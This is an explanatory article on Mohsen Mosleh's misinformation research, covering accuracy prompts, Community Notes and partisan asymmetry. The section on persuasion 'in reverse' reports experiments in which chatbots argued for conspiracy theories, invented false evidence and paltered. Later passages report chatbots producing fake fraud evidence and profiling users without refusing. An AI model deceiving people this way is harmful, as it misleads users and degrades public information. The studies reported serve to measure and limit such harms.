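# Mohsen Mosleh on misinformation research and generative AI

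## What Mosleh has said about generative AI

Mohsen Mosleh is a social data scientist who studies how false and misleading content spreads on social media and what might slow it. He has been an associate professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, a department of the University of Oxford, since October 2024. He is also a fellow of Wolfson College and a research affiliate at the MIT Sloan School of Management. His institute staff page, *Dr Mohsen Mosleh*, places his work between data science and cognitive psychology. Much of it consists of large field experiments, in which researchers intervene on a live platform, for example by replying to a user with a correction, and record how users react.

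Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person sharing it knows it is false. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads on purpose. Because nobody can check every claim in millions of posts, researchers often count low-quality news, which is news from outlets that raters judge unreliable, though these outlets can also publish true stories. Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video on request. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text to write and answer in ordinary language. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X (formerly Twitter), runs on an LLM. When a user asks Grok whether a post is true, its answer is an AI fact-check.

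### The podcast answer of early 2025

Mosleh has made only a few short, direct remarks on generative AI. The fullest was an answer of about forty seconds near the end of *Why social media is the new frontier for misinformation*, a 25-minute Oxford Internet Institute podcast from March 2025. The host, Veena McCoole, had asked what generative AI, deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, audio or video) and changing algorithms would mean for misinformation.

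Mosleh said that people already see "multimodal" misinformation, which mixes text with images, sound or video, and will continue to see it. He expects it to be more realistic, aimed at particular audiences and produced on a larger scale. (His words about targeting are garbled in the Oxford Internet Institute's transcript, but the meaning is clear enough.) He also said that AI can fight misinformation at scale. He cited recent work by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, in which conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and added that AI can scale up fact-checking.

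Mosleh cited a study for the benefit of generative AI but not for the harm. He gave no figure for how much more misinformation he expects or how much more convincing it will be, so his prediction of harm is best taken as an informed expectation.

The other guest was Cameron Martel, then finishing a doctorate at MIT Sloan, who has worked with Mosleh on several papers. Martel's main worry was scale. Generative AI makes posts easier to produce, so people with bad intentions can flood a platform with them, including scams that cost users money. He was less concerned that LLMs would make such content more persuasive than "that they'll just be so much more of it". Mosleh had named scale too, but the difference in emphasis has practical consequences. A platform worried about realism needs ways to tell fabricated videos from real ones, while one worried about volume needs moderation that scales as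 easily as the content does, which Martel said researchers and companies would struggle with. The harm from extra volume also depends on who sees and shares it, and Mosleh's earlier research on attention and sharing is more relevant to that than anything he said in the podcast.

### The study behind the hopeful half

Psychologists have often explained conspiracy beliefs by the needs they meet, such as the need for certainty or control. On that account, facts should do little to change believers' minds, because at some level they want to believe. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that the facts offered had been too generic. Committed believers often know more details about the event than the sceptics who argue with them, and two people may believe the same theory because of different evidence. An LLM can draw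 on broad knowledge to answer the particular points a person raises.

Participants in their two experiments described, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, summarized this in one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only people who rated it above the midpoint continued. The treatment group then had a three-round written conversation with the model. The researchers had given it each participant's reasons and instructed it to argue them out of the belief. The control group discussed an unrelated topic with the model. The conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average, and the researchers told everyone they were talking to an AI.

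In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. In the second, it fell by 12.3 points more. Both differences are roughly a fifth of the treated participants' starting belief. The researchers followed up with people from the first experiment after ten days and again after two months, and found no significant rebound. The effect was smaller (about 6 points) among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, and larger among those who already trusted generative AI. Only about 27% of treated participants in the first experiment dropped below the midpoint of the belief scale.

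Those numbers come from the version published in *Science* in September 2024. In 2026 the journal attached an expression of concern, a formal warning of possible problems with the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that problems with the public dataset had made some of the reported values hard to reproduce, and that the authors told the journal they had applied their screening criteria inconsistently. The authors maintained that a reanalysis supported the findings, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The corrected data archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, followed in September 2026 and reduces the main sample from 2,190 people to 2,044. The effect is still about 20% and still present after two months, so Mosleh's example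 remains valid, though the exact estimates above predate the correction.

Later experiments had similar results. *Just the facts*, a follow-up with 1,297 people, varied the conversation in eight ways to find out why it works, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested the method on 789 US adults in the days after the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life, before theories about the shooting had settled. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that researchers at Cornell, MIT and Carnegie Mellon have shown that chatbots can counter such theories while they are still emerging. Much of this evidence comes from one group of collaborators, so a replication by an unconnected team would strengthen it more than another success from the same group.

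### The same method in reverse

An LLM that can talk people out of a conspiracy theory may also be able to talk them into one. Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested this with a larger team and released the first results in January 2026. By July the work had grown to four experiments with 3,996 Americans. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a theory of their own choosing, with a starting belief between 25 and 75 on the same scale. They randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for the theory ("bunking") or against it ("debunking"). In every experiment except the third, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence.

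| Model | Points toward belief when arguing for the theory | Points toward disbelief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
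| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two experiments, persuasion worked about equally well on average in both directions. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference, as the standard GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the version with its safeguards removed. In the first experiment, however, debunking more often produced large changes in belief, with 16% of people in the debunking group moving by 40 points or more, compared with 7% in the bunking group. Arguing for a theory tended to persuade many people that there might be something in it, while arguing against it led a smaller number to drop it almost entirely.

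Correction also reversed the induced beliefs. After the bunking conversation, participants read that the AI had probably misled them, and a new instance of GPT-4o, given the full transcript, rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, leaving participants less inclined to believe the theory than they were at the start.

This is encouraging, but the conditions for correction were about as favourable as possible. The correction came within minutes, opened with an admission of deceit, and was written by a model that had access to exactly what the first one had claimed. Someone misled by a chatbot at home gets none of these advantages. And because the researchers rightly corrected every participant before they left, their experiments cannot show how long an induced belief would last if left uncorrected. The two-month durability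 in the 2024 study applies only to debunking.

Safeguards did work when they addressed truthfulness directly. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracies and left it about as effective at debunking them. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model, limited to facts, argued against the theory instead. The remaining effect came largely from paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, which is difficult for fact-checkers to address because no single claim is wrong. GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, mostly would not promote the theories even when allowed to lie, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

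The last experiment also asked participants to write a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. Sharing is closer to Mosleh's own subject than private belief is. Debunking cut the proportion of people who would publish a post supporting the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Bunking raised it by less than nine points with Claude, Gemini and Grok, and none of those increases was statistically significant. People whom the AI had partly persuaded seem to have been reluctant to say so in public. The finding is only suggestive because participants were stating intentions about mock posts, but it makes it less likely that persuasive chatbots would directly affect what people share.

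Mosleh's view that generative AI can both harm and help still holds, but it needs amending. In the podcast, he attributed the harm to fabricated content and the benefit to corrective conversation. In the 2026 experiments, conversations with the same models could do either, depending on the instructions the models were given. The study he cited is therefore good evidence that AI *can* correct beliefs, but weak evidence that it will tend to. That depends on who writes the instructions and what the developer has trained the model to refuse.

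The results are less of a challenge to Martel, who was talking about posts in a feed, which most people scroll past. The experiments tested several minutes of one-to-one argument with people who had agreed to take part.

### Fraud, cybersecurity and what governments should do

In October 2025 Mosleh and two cybersecurity specialists, Jamie Saunders and Confidence Staveley, wrote a short essay for the World Economic Forum, *Why cybersecurity and information integrity are two sides of the same coin*. "Information integrity" here means the effort to keep public information accurate and trustworthy. Mosleh and his co-authors say that misinformation and disinformation are eroding trust in information sources across all sectors, at a time when governments and technologies such as AI depend on accurate information. They argue that attackers already combine breaking into systems with deceiving the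 people who use them, often within one campaign, while defenders work in separate communities.

The essay discusses AI mainly in connection with crime. The authors see growing evidence that criminals use deception for fraud and extortion, with advances in AI making older schemes more effective. Their two examples are business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to get a payment approved, and push-payment fraud, in which the victim is tricked into making the transfer personally. The essay gives no figures for either, so it supports the direction of the trend but gives little indication of its size. This concern with fraud fits Martel's remark about scams, and it widens a field that, by the authors' account, has concentrated on political and ideological threats.

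They want to borrow threat intelligence from cybersecurity, which is the systematic study of who attacks, with what tools and in what order. Security teams break an attack into stages (a "kill chain") so that when they recognise an early stage, they can anticipate and interrupt the next. They also pursue the attackers themselves. Misinformation research has looked more at the audience and at why some people are easier to mislead. The authors would like the two fields to learn from each other by including psychological manipulation in attack models, sharing intelligence about campaigns, and helping the groups most at risk earlier.

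The approach suits disinformation better than misinformation. A kill chain needs an adversary, but Mosleh said in the podcast that most people who share false content do so through inattention or confusion. Threat intelligence could help stop the campaign that plants a false story, but it is much less useful once ordinary users are sharing the story in good faith.

Mosleh's requests to governments, also from the podcast, are more conventional. He said they can:

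- pass laws that make social media companies accountable for the content on their platforms;
- require more transparency and give researchers access to platform data;
- support fact-checking organisations and work with them.

He credited the European Union's Digital Services Act as a first effort on transparency and data access, but said that independent researchers still don't have nearly enough access at scale. He also put some responsibility on the platforms' design, saying that likes and comments draw users' attention away from accuracy. He said companies could choose to draw it back, for instance with accuracy prompts, which are short reminders to consider whether content is true before sharing it.

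Martel pointed out that in the United States the companies largely make these decisions themselves. Meta had just announced the end of its American partnership with professional fact-checkers. It planned to move to something like Community Notes, the system on X in which users write and rate notes that add context to posts.

None of these proposals mentions AI. Data access would help anyone who wants to study chatbots on social media. But the safeguard that mattered most in the 2026 experiments was a model that will not produce arguments for falsehoods. That is a choice for AI developers, and Mosleh addresses his list to platforms. Platforms and AI developers overlap on X, where Grok answers users. Elsewhere, a law about social media content might not cover private conversations with a chatbot. It is unclear whether Mosleh would extend his requests to AI developers.

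### Later statements, and elections

Mosleh returned to the subject briefly in April 2025 in *How can we encourage engagement with online fact-checking?* (Mosleh, 2025), which discusses what makes people respond to a correction. He suggested that the findings could inform the design of interventions "both human and automated", but did not elaborate on the automated kind.

Mosleh's most recent statement is more definite. In the abstract of a May 2026 talk, *Echo Platforms & Conversational Corrections*, he says that fact-checking by AI "is already operating at scale" and changes beliefs about as much as professional fact-checking does. In the podcast, he had described this as something AI could do. By 2026 he had data on nearly 1.7 million requests that X users had made to chatbots. He also describes partisan differences in who uses these tools and who trusts them, a complication he had not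 mentioned a year earlier.

Mosleh has said almost nothing in public about generative AI and elections. The podcast answer does not mention elections, the essay refers to democratic processes only as something the field has already studied, and the talk abstract covers political orientation but not votes or campaigns. Others close to his work have addressed the subject. Simon and Altay argue in *Generative AI and elections* that current concerns are "overblown in light of the available evidence". Felix Simon is a research associate at Mosleh's institute, but the position is not Mosleh's. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), Hopkins, Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested AI conversations before the 2024 presidential election on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 vote. The conversations reduced their confidence in those claims, most of all among the firmest believers. The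 study extends the research Mosleh cited to an electoral subject, and it is reasonable to guess that he finds it encouraging, but he has not said so.

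## Why people share false news, and what more AI content would change

The harm AI-made misinformation causes depends on why people share false stories, which Mosleh was studying well before ChatGPT appeared.

### The inattention account

One explanation is that people knowingly share falsehoods for partisan gain or to get noticed. Another is that they are confused and think the story is true. A third, the inattention account, is that many people could tell that a story was false and would rather not spread it, but share it because they never stop to ask whether it is true. Mosleh blames this inattention on the pull of likes and comments. He added in the Oxford Internet Institute podcast that inattentive sharers are not necessarily lazy thinkers, because people who normally think hard about what they read also make this mistake online.

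The main evidence comes from *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, which Gordon Pennycook, Mosleh, David Rand and three colleagues published in *Nature* in March 2021. *On social media, most people do care about accurate news* (Dizikes, 2021) describes the experiments. In the first, 1,015 Americans saw 36 news items, half of them false, and answered questions about accuracy and sharing. They would consider sharing 37.4% of the false items that suited their politics, but judged only 18.2% of such items accurate. Most also said accuracy was very important when sharing news.

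The second experiment was designed to close that gap. Half of the 1,507 participants first rated the accuracy of just one nonpolitical headline, an early form of the accuracy prompt. People who didn't get the prompt said they would share about 33% of true stories and 28% of false ones, compared with 34% and 22% among those who did. Two more experiments gave similar results. The drop in false sharing is evidence against the idea that people mostly share false news knowingly. As *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* points out, a reminder should have little effect on someone who already knows a story is false and wants to share it anyway.

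Survey answers only show what people intend to do, so the team also studied behaviour on Twitter. They used bot accounts to message 5,379 users who regularly shared links to misinformation sites, asking each whether a random nonpolitical headline was accurate. Afterwards, these users shared news from outlets that professional fact-checkers rated more highly. The study tracked real behaviour among people who are fairly hard to influence, but it measured the quality of the outlets rather than the truth of each story.

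A final experiment, with 710 people, produced the breakdown of why people share false news that Mosleh still quotes. Participants had to judge the accuracy of every story before deciding whether to share it. The proportion of false stories they would share fell from about 30% to 15%, so the researchers attributed half of the original sharing to inattention. They attributed another 33% to confusion, because participants believed those stories were true. In the remaining 16%, participants were willing to share stories they recognised as false.

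In the podcast Mosleh rounded this to 50% inattention, 35% confusion and 15% intent, and spoke of percentages of people, but the calculation was about headlines. The same person can share one false story without thinking and a second because they believe it, so the 15% does not mean that roughly one user in seven knowingly shares false news.

### How much a prompt can do

The 50% figure is closer to a ceiling than to the effect of a single accuracy prompt. It was reached when people had to rate every story, which no platform is likely to require. In the second experiment, one prompt cut the sharing of false stories from 28% to 22%, or by about a fifth.

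Later estimates are smaller. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, pooled all 20 relevant experiments that their group had run between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. Prompts reduced intentions to share false headlines by 10% relative to the control group. The effect was about the same for politics and COVID-19 and did not fade noticeably over successive headlines.

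An outside team, Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), repeated an earlier COVID-19 experiment with 701 people in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* and found no effect from the accuracy prompt. After adding another 882 people, they found a small effect. The gap between willingness to share true and false headlines was 0.14 standard deviations with the prompt and 0.10 without it. Prompts probably do work, but weakly. They are appealing because they cost almost nothing and don't require anyone to check the content first.

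Roozenbeek and colleagues also found that the prompt reduced sharing most for headlines that people already perceived as less accurate. A reminder to think about accuracy helps if thinking would reveal the problem, so it would not help with AI-generated fakes that still seem accurate after people think about them.

Take 100 shared falsehoods, divided as Mosleh divides them. Suppose that a prompt stops 10 of them, as in the pooled estimate, and that all 10 come from the inattentive group. Generative AI could change the starting point in at least two ways:

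| Situation | Shared through inattention | Shared in error | Shared knowingly | Total | Stopped by a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosleh's rounded split | 50 | 35 | 15 | 100 | 10 |
| Fakes become harder to spot | 30 | 55 | 15 | 100 | 6 |
| Twice as much of the same content | 100 | 70 | 30 | 200 | 20 |

In the middle row, 20 falsehoods that people would have caught on reflection are now convincing enough to pass. The prompt stops 6 falsehoods instead of 10, and even making everyone rate every story would stop only 30. In the last row, the prompt stops the same proportion of falsehoods as before, but 180 still get through. Accuracy prompts therefore keep their modest value if Cameron Martel is right that volume is the main worry. They lose some of that value if realism is the bigger change, and platforms would then need corrections or labels that give people information they could not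 work out for themselves.

This is an inference from Mosleh's research, not one of its findings. The numbers in the lower two rows are invented, and the 2021 experiments did not compare AI-made fakes with ordinary ones. The sharp distinction between inattention and confusion is also a simplification, since a reminder might lead some people to look a story up.

### What earns engagement

In a more recent study, published in *PNAS* in 2025, Mosleh and his co-authors analysed how much attention 10 million posts with news links received on seven social media platforms. They judged each post's quality by the outlet it linked to. According to the Oxford Internet Institute (2025), users' lower-quality posts consistently drew more attention than their higher-quality ones on every platform, including the left-leaning ones.

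The comparison is between posts by the same author, which rules out the explanation that people who link to low-quality outlets simply have more followers.

People post far more high-quality news, and it gets more engagement in total, even though low-quality news gets more per post. In a made-up example, someone posts 90 links to reliable outlets that get 10 likes each, and 10 links to unreliable outlets that get 15 each. The reliable links collect 900 likes and the unreliable ones 150, but that person can still expect more likes from posting an unreliable link than a reliable one.

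In the podcast, Mosleh said more loosely that unreliable and false content is "significantly shared more" than true information and attracts more engagement, after controlling for political lean and who created the post. A listener could easily take this to mean that more false news than true news circulates. The 2025 study supports the narrower claim about engagement per post, and it concerns unreliable outlets, not stories shown to be false.

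Content from lower-quality sources gets slightly more likes, and Mosleh thinks likes distract people from accuracy. This gives someone who can produce such content cheaply with an LLM a reason to post more of it. However, the study did not test AI-made content, so it is unclear whether that content would also get more likes.

### Guessing who someone is from a username

Targeting is the part of Mosleh's forecast with the most direct evidence from his own work. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an LLM that can browse the web could look up a stranger's profile on X and guess what sort of person they are. Mosleh is one of the paper's four authors; Meysam Alizadeh designed the study and wrote the first draft.

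The team created 48 accounts, one for each combination of four age groups, two genders, two political leanings and three social classes. GPT-4o wrote 30 posts for each account, and research assistants published them over 15 days. X suspended 21 of the accounts, most of them after the team had made them public, leaving 27. The researchers then gave three models only the usernames and asked for the four attributes. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 did best on gender. A browsing version of Meta's small Llama 3 model barely beat chance even on gender.

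With 27 accounts, none of the finer differences was statistically significant. However, the models guessed gender and politics about as accurately for suspended accounts, where they could see only a name and a picture, as for live ones, so at least some of this "profiling" is stereotyping from a first name.

The researchers ran a better test on real users, 1,384 people from a 2018 survey led by Mosleh who had reported their age, gender, class and politics and whose accounts were still active. GPT-4o scored above 50% on all four attributes, and o3 did so on all but politics. Gender was again the easiest to guess. GPT-4o did significantly worse with conservatives than with liberals or moderates.

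Alizadeh and colleagues call these results substantially better than chance, since there were four age groups and three categories each for class and politics. But the team had merged the three middle answers on class into "middle class" and the three middle answers on politics into "moderate", so a program that always gave the middle answer might also have passed 50%. The stronger finding is that the models retrieved the profiles without ever refusing, at almost no cost to the user.

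The paper recommends that LLM providers restrict this ability in products for the general public and keep controlled access for verified researchers, who have lost much of their access to platform data. Mosleh co-wrote the paper, but he did not ask anything of AI developers in the podcast.

Knowing roughly who someone is is not enough to change their mind. The message has to reach them, they have to pay attention to it, and the tailoring has to make it more convincing than a good general message. Alizadeh and colleagues did not test any of these conditions.

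### The case that AI will change little

The most thorough sceptics are Felix Simon and Sacha Altay. They first made the argument with Hugo Mercier in 2023, and *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) extends it to elections with evidence from 2024.

Simon and Altay argue that extra misinformation would matter only if people wanted more than they could already find, and they see no sign of that. False stories were cheap to make long before AI, and the internet already holds far more of them than anyone reads. Consumption is concentrated in a small group who go looking for them. *Misinformation reloaded?*, the earlier paper by Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), adds a rough calculation. Because reliable content is so much more common, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content to shift the balance toward misinformation.

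In their view, realism matters less than it seems to, because crude fakes already work. An old photograph with a false caption will satisfy someone who likes the story it supports. People also judge a video largely by who posted it, and AI can hardly make an unknown account as trusted as the BBC.

On persuasion, Simon and Altay cite a review of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans voted for in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters were each shown an average of 754 political ads over eight months, with minimal impact. They also cite a study in which GPT-4's messages were persuasive, but those tailored to individual readers did no better than untailored ones. Delivering messages still costs money, and voters tend to dislike ads that seem to use too much information about them.

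Much of this evidence concerns ads and single messages. Simon and Altay accept that conversations with LLMs can shift opinions considerably, but note that researchers paid people to have them. Their argument also relied partly on campaigns being slow to adopt AI. In 2024, campaigns mostly used it for chores such as drafting emails. They are no longer slow to adopt it, at least for making ads.

### The 2026 midterms

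American political campaigns used AI heavily in 2026. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI by early September. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the later total of $187 million was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) cites a report that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure.

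The ads do not seem to have worked. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, describes heavy Republican losses at all levels of the ballot. James Talarico, one of the candidates most often shown in deepfakes, won the Senate race in Texas. Simon and Altay would have predicted this, but it is weak evidence. Nobody knows how Talarico would have done without the deepfakes, and the ads could have helped Republicans a little even though they lost. An AI-made ad also isn't necessarily misinformation.

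Few voters seem to have used chatbots for information about the election. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, cite a Pew survey in which 8% of US adults said they had. They also report an audit in which chatbot answers about when, where and how to vote were mostly accurate, at about 92 to 95%, with lower scores in Spanish.

During the campaign, the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University's law school, tested popular chatbots with election conspiracy theories, and they disputed every one. But in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), the center's Lawrence Norden explains that the AI tools his team used also produced convincing fake evidence of fraud. The chatbots were "uniformly bad" at recognising AI-made images, and sometimes called an image real that they had created themselves. This makes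 the confusion problem worse, because even a user who stops to think and asks a chatbot whether a picture is genuine may come away more confident in a fake.

Foreign operations have also got around readers' distrust of unknown sources by placing AI-written stories in real outlets and relying on those outlets' reputations. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes an Iranian effort to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. The operatives wrote the stories with ChatGPT and attributed them to seven imaginary reporters. OpenAI detected and stopped the effort, but some legitimate outlets published the stories.

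Votes may be the wrong thing to measure. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University discuss 11 false stories that a Russian campaign spread about Volodymyr Zelenskyy, such as one about his wife buying Cartier jewellery. On average, each story made up about 8% of all conversation about him on X in the week after it appeared. Linvill thinks the aim was to change what people talk about, regardless of what they believe. But the campaign relied on influencers and on communities that wanted the stories to be true, so it also illustrates the demand that Simon and Altay describe, and the 8% does not measure what AI contributed.

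Mosleh's own findings partly support both sides. The seven-platform study favours the sceptics, because reliable news still gets most of the engagement and the engagement premium for poor sources suggests that some audiences want them. The 2021 study is harder for them to explain, because half of the sharing of false news disappeared once people had to judge each story. If demand explained most sharing, people should mainly be passing on falsehoods that they believe or don't mind, and a reminder about accuracy should change little. Much of the sharing that remained was honest error, which better fakes could increase.

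Simon and Altay could fairly reply that the researchers showed false stories to every participant. Half of the items in the first survey were false, a far higher proportion than ordinary users see. The 2021 split describes only what people do once they have seen a falsehood. So far, the sceptics have the better evidence on whether AI will cause many more people to see one.

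## Partisan differences in sharing, and who listens to corrections

In most American data, conservatives share more low-quality news than liberals do. Researchers call this a partisan asymmetry, a difference between political sides in how often they share misleading content or have it flagged. It complicates any attempt to limit misinformation, because a rule applied equally to everyone will affect conservatives more, and they may suspect its enforcers of bias.

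### What unequal flagging can show

Suppose two political sides each publish 100 posts. Side A's include 20 false ones and side B's include 10. A rule that catches 90% of false posts from either side flags 18 from A and 9 from B, so A gets twice as many flags even though it hasn't been treated unfairly.

The same totals can also come from a biased system, and a biased system can produce equal totals. All the numbers here are invented:

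| Situation | False posts, A | False posts, B | Caught, A | Caught, B | Flagged, A | Flagged, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral rule, unequal sharing | 20 | 10 | 90% | 90% | 18 | 9 |
| Biased rule, equal sharing | 20 | 20 | 90% | 45% | 18 | 9 |
| Biased rule, unequal sharing | 20 | 10 | 45% | 90% | 9 | 9 |

So unequal flagging alone cannot show whether the flagging is biased. Telling the first two rows apart requires measuring what each side shares without relying on the flags.

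### Suspensions after the 2020 election

Mosleh, Qi Yang, Tauhid Zaman, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand attempted this in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, published in *Nature* in October 2024. Mosleh describes the design in *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024). The team identified 100,000 Twitter users who had posted election hashtags in October 2020 and randomly sampled 9,000, half of whom had used #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. They recorded which news sites each person had linked to in the month before the election. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

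Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites. Because critics often accuse fact-checkers of leaning left, the team also asked ordinary people to rate the sites. According to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*, this panel had 970 members, balanced between Republicans and Democrats. The panelists gave fairly high ratings to the *New York Post* and the *Daily Mail* as well as to *The New York Times*, and their lowest ratings to sites such as Before It's News and Real News Right Now.

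The median user of Trump hashtags had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median user of Biden hashtags, based on the balanced panel's ratings. Trump supporters still shared far more such links when the researchers counted only Republicans' ratings. Mosleh said the difference "can't be written off as the result of political bias in the ratings".

This makes the first row of the table plausible for Twitter, but it doesn't establish that Twitter was neutral. As Reason points out, nobody knows for sure why the company suspended these particular accounts. The two ratios are close (4.4 for suspensions, 4 for links), but one is a ratio of accounts and the other of links, so their similarity is weak evidence about the cause. The researchers accept that their analysis does not rule out bias.

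The researchers did not conclude that conservatives are naturally more inclined to share falsehoods. Conservatives may have seen more of them, perhaps because conservative politicians and commentators were sharing more at the time.

### How a Community Note gets published

Rating news sites leaves out posts without links and treats every story from a site alike. Mosleh and Rand worked with Thomas Renault, an economist in Paris, on a second test that uses Community Notes to avoid both problems.

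Contributors are the X users who write and rate Community Notes. A new note has the status "Needs More Ratings", and only contributors can see it. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) counts over 2.2 million notes and about 184 million ratings up to December 2025.

An early version of the system, then called Birdwatch, recommended a note if 84% of its ratings were "helpful". An organised group could meet that threshold by itself. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, a "bridging algorithm" that looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. It predicts how user *u* will rate note *n*:

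predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u · f_n)

Here μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and i_u is how generous this rater is. The terms f_u and f_n describe the viewpoints of the rater and the note, which the algorithm infers from past ratings without data on anyone's party. Their product is positive when the viewpoints match and negative when they are opposed. The last term, i_n, is the helpfulness left after accounting for viewpoint and generosity, and it serves as the note's score.

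If nearly everyone on the left likes a note and nearly everyone on the right dislikes it, the viewpoint term accounts for the pattern, so i_n stays low and the public never sees the note. If most people on both sides like a note, viewpoint cannot explain its popularity, so i_n has to be high. The algorithm measures agreement rather than truth, but a one-sided crowd will find it much harder to get a note shown than it would under a simple vote.

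### The 2.3 figure

*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) examined 218,382 English-language notes written between January 2023 and June 2024. About 60% were on posts by Republicans. Only 19,569 notes reached "helpful" status, with 13,658 on Republicans' posts and 5,911 on Democrats', a ratio of 2.3 to 1.

Two factors contribute roughly equally to the gap. Contributors wrote 1.5 times as many notes on Republicans' posts as on Democrats', and those notes were about 1.5 times as likely to be rated helpful (10.4% compared with 6.8%). Many of the notes that failed were probably prompted more by political irritation than by errors in the posts. Contributors proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, and only 13 were rated helpful. The Republican share of flagged posts ranged by topic from 64% for the economy to 82% for health.

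The 2.3 figure is a ratio of totals, so it could simply mean that Republicans post more. To check, the researchers collected 474,394 random English posts containing the word "the". Democrats had written more of them than Republicans, even after Elon Musk bought the platform and the Republican share rose. The ratio per post may therefore be higher than 2.3. But views would have been a better basis for comparison than posts, since contributors can only write notes on what they see.

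An early draft of *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* put the difference at 67%, compared with 131% in a later draft. The gap probably comes from how the researchers worked out each author's party, which X does not record. A method that Mosleh and Rand had developed, based on which political figures an account follows, gives 1.7 times as many flagged posts for Republicans, or about 67% more. A different method based on social connections gives 2.1 times as many. For the published result, the team used both methods, asked GPT-4o mini to read an author's recent posts where the two disagreed or one was missing, and kept only authors on whom at least two of the three methods agreed. This gave 2.3 times as many, or 131% more. Removing authors whose politics were ambiguous probably increased the difference. Republicans are flagged more often in all of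 these analyses, but how much more depends on the method.

In a statement from Wolfson College, Oxford, Mosleh said the result "undercuts the logic" Musk and Mark Zuckerberg gave for dropping fact-checkers, which was that they are biased against Republicans. He is right that biased fact-checkers cannot explain a gap that also appears without fact-checkers. But the fact-checkers could still have had some bias even if the difference in sharing is real.

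### Who chooses the posts, and other objections

Community Notes contributors choose which posts to write about. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, a 2025 review, cites evidence that they judge political opponents' posts more harshly and are more likely to call opponents' notes unhelpful. If most contributors were Democrats, Republicans would therefore attract more notes whatever they posted.

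Renault and colleagues reply that the bridging algorithm should shrink this kind of imbalance. Instead, the Republican share rose from 60% of proposed notes to 70% of helpful ones. This is a good answer to the charge that partisan raters produced the result, but a weaker one to the concern about uneven searching, because the algorithm can't assess a misleading post that nobody wrote a note about.

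Mosleh's later work makes that problem harder to dismiss. *Request a Note* (Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, studied 98,685 posts for which at least five X users had requested a note. Contributors were more likely to write notes on the Republicans' posts than on the Democrats', in an analysis that also considered how misleading GPT-4.1 judged each post to be. But the users who request notes disproportionately pick Democrats' posts, according to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026). That paper leaves open whether such partisan gaps come from selection bias or a real difference in misinformation. Because contributors and requesters pick such different posts, 2.3 is not a reliable measure of how much more misinformation Republicans share.

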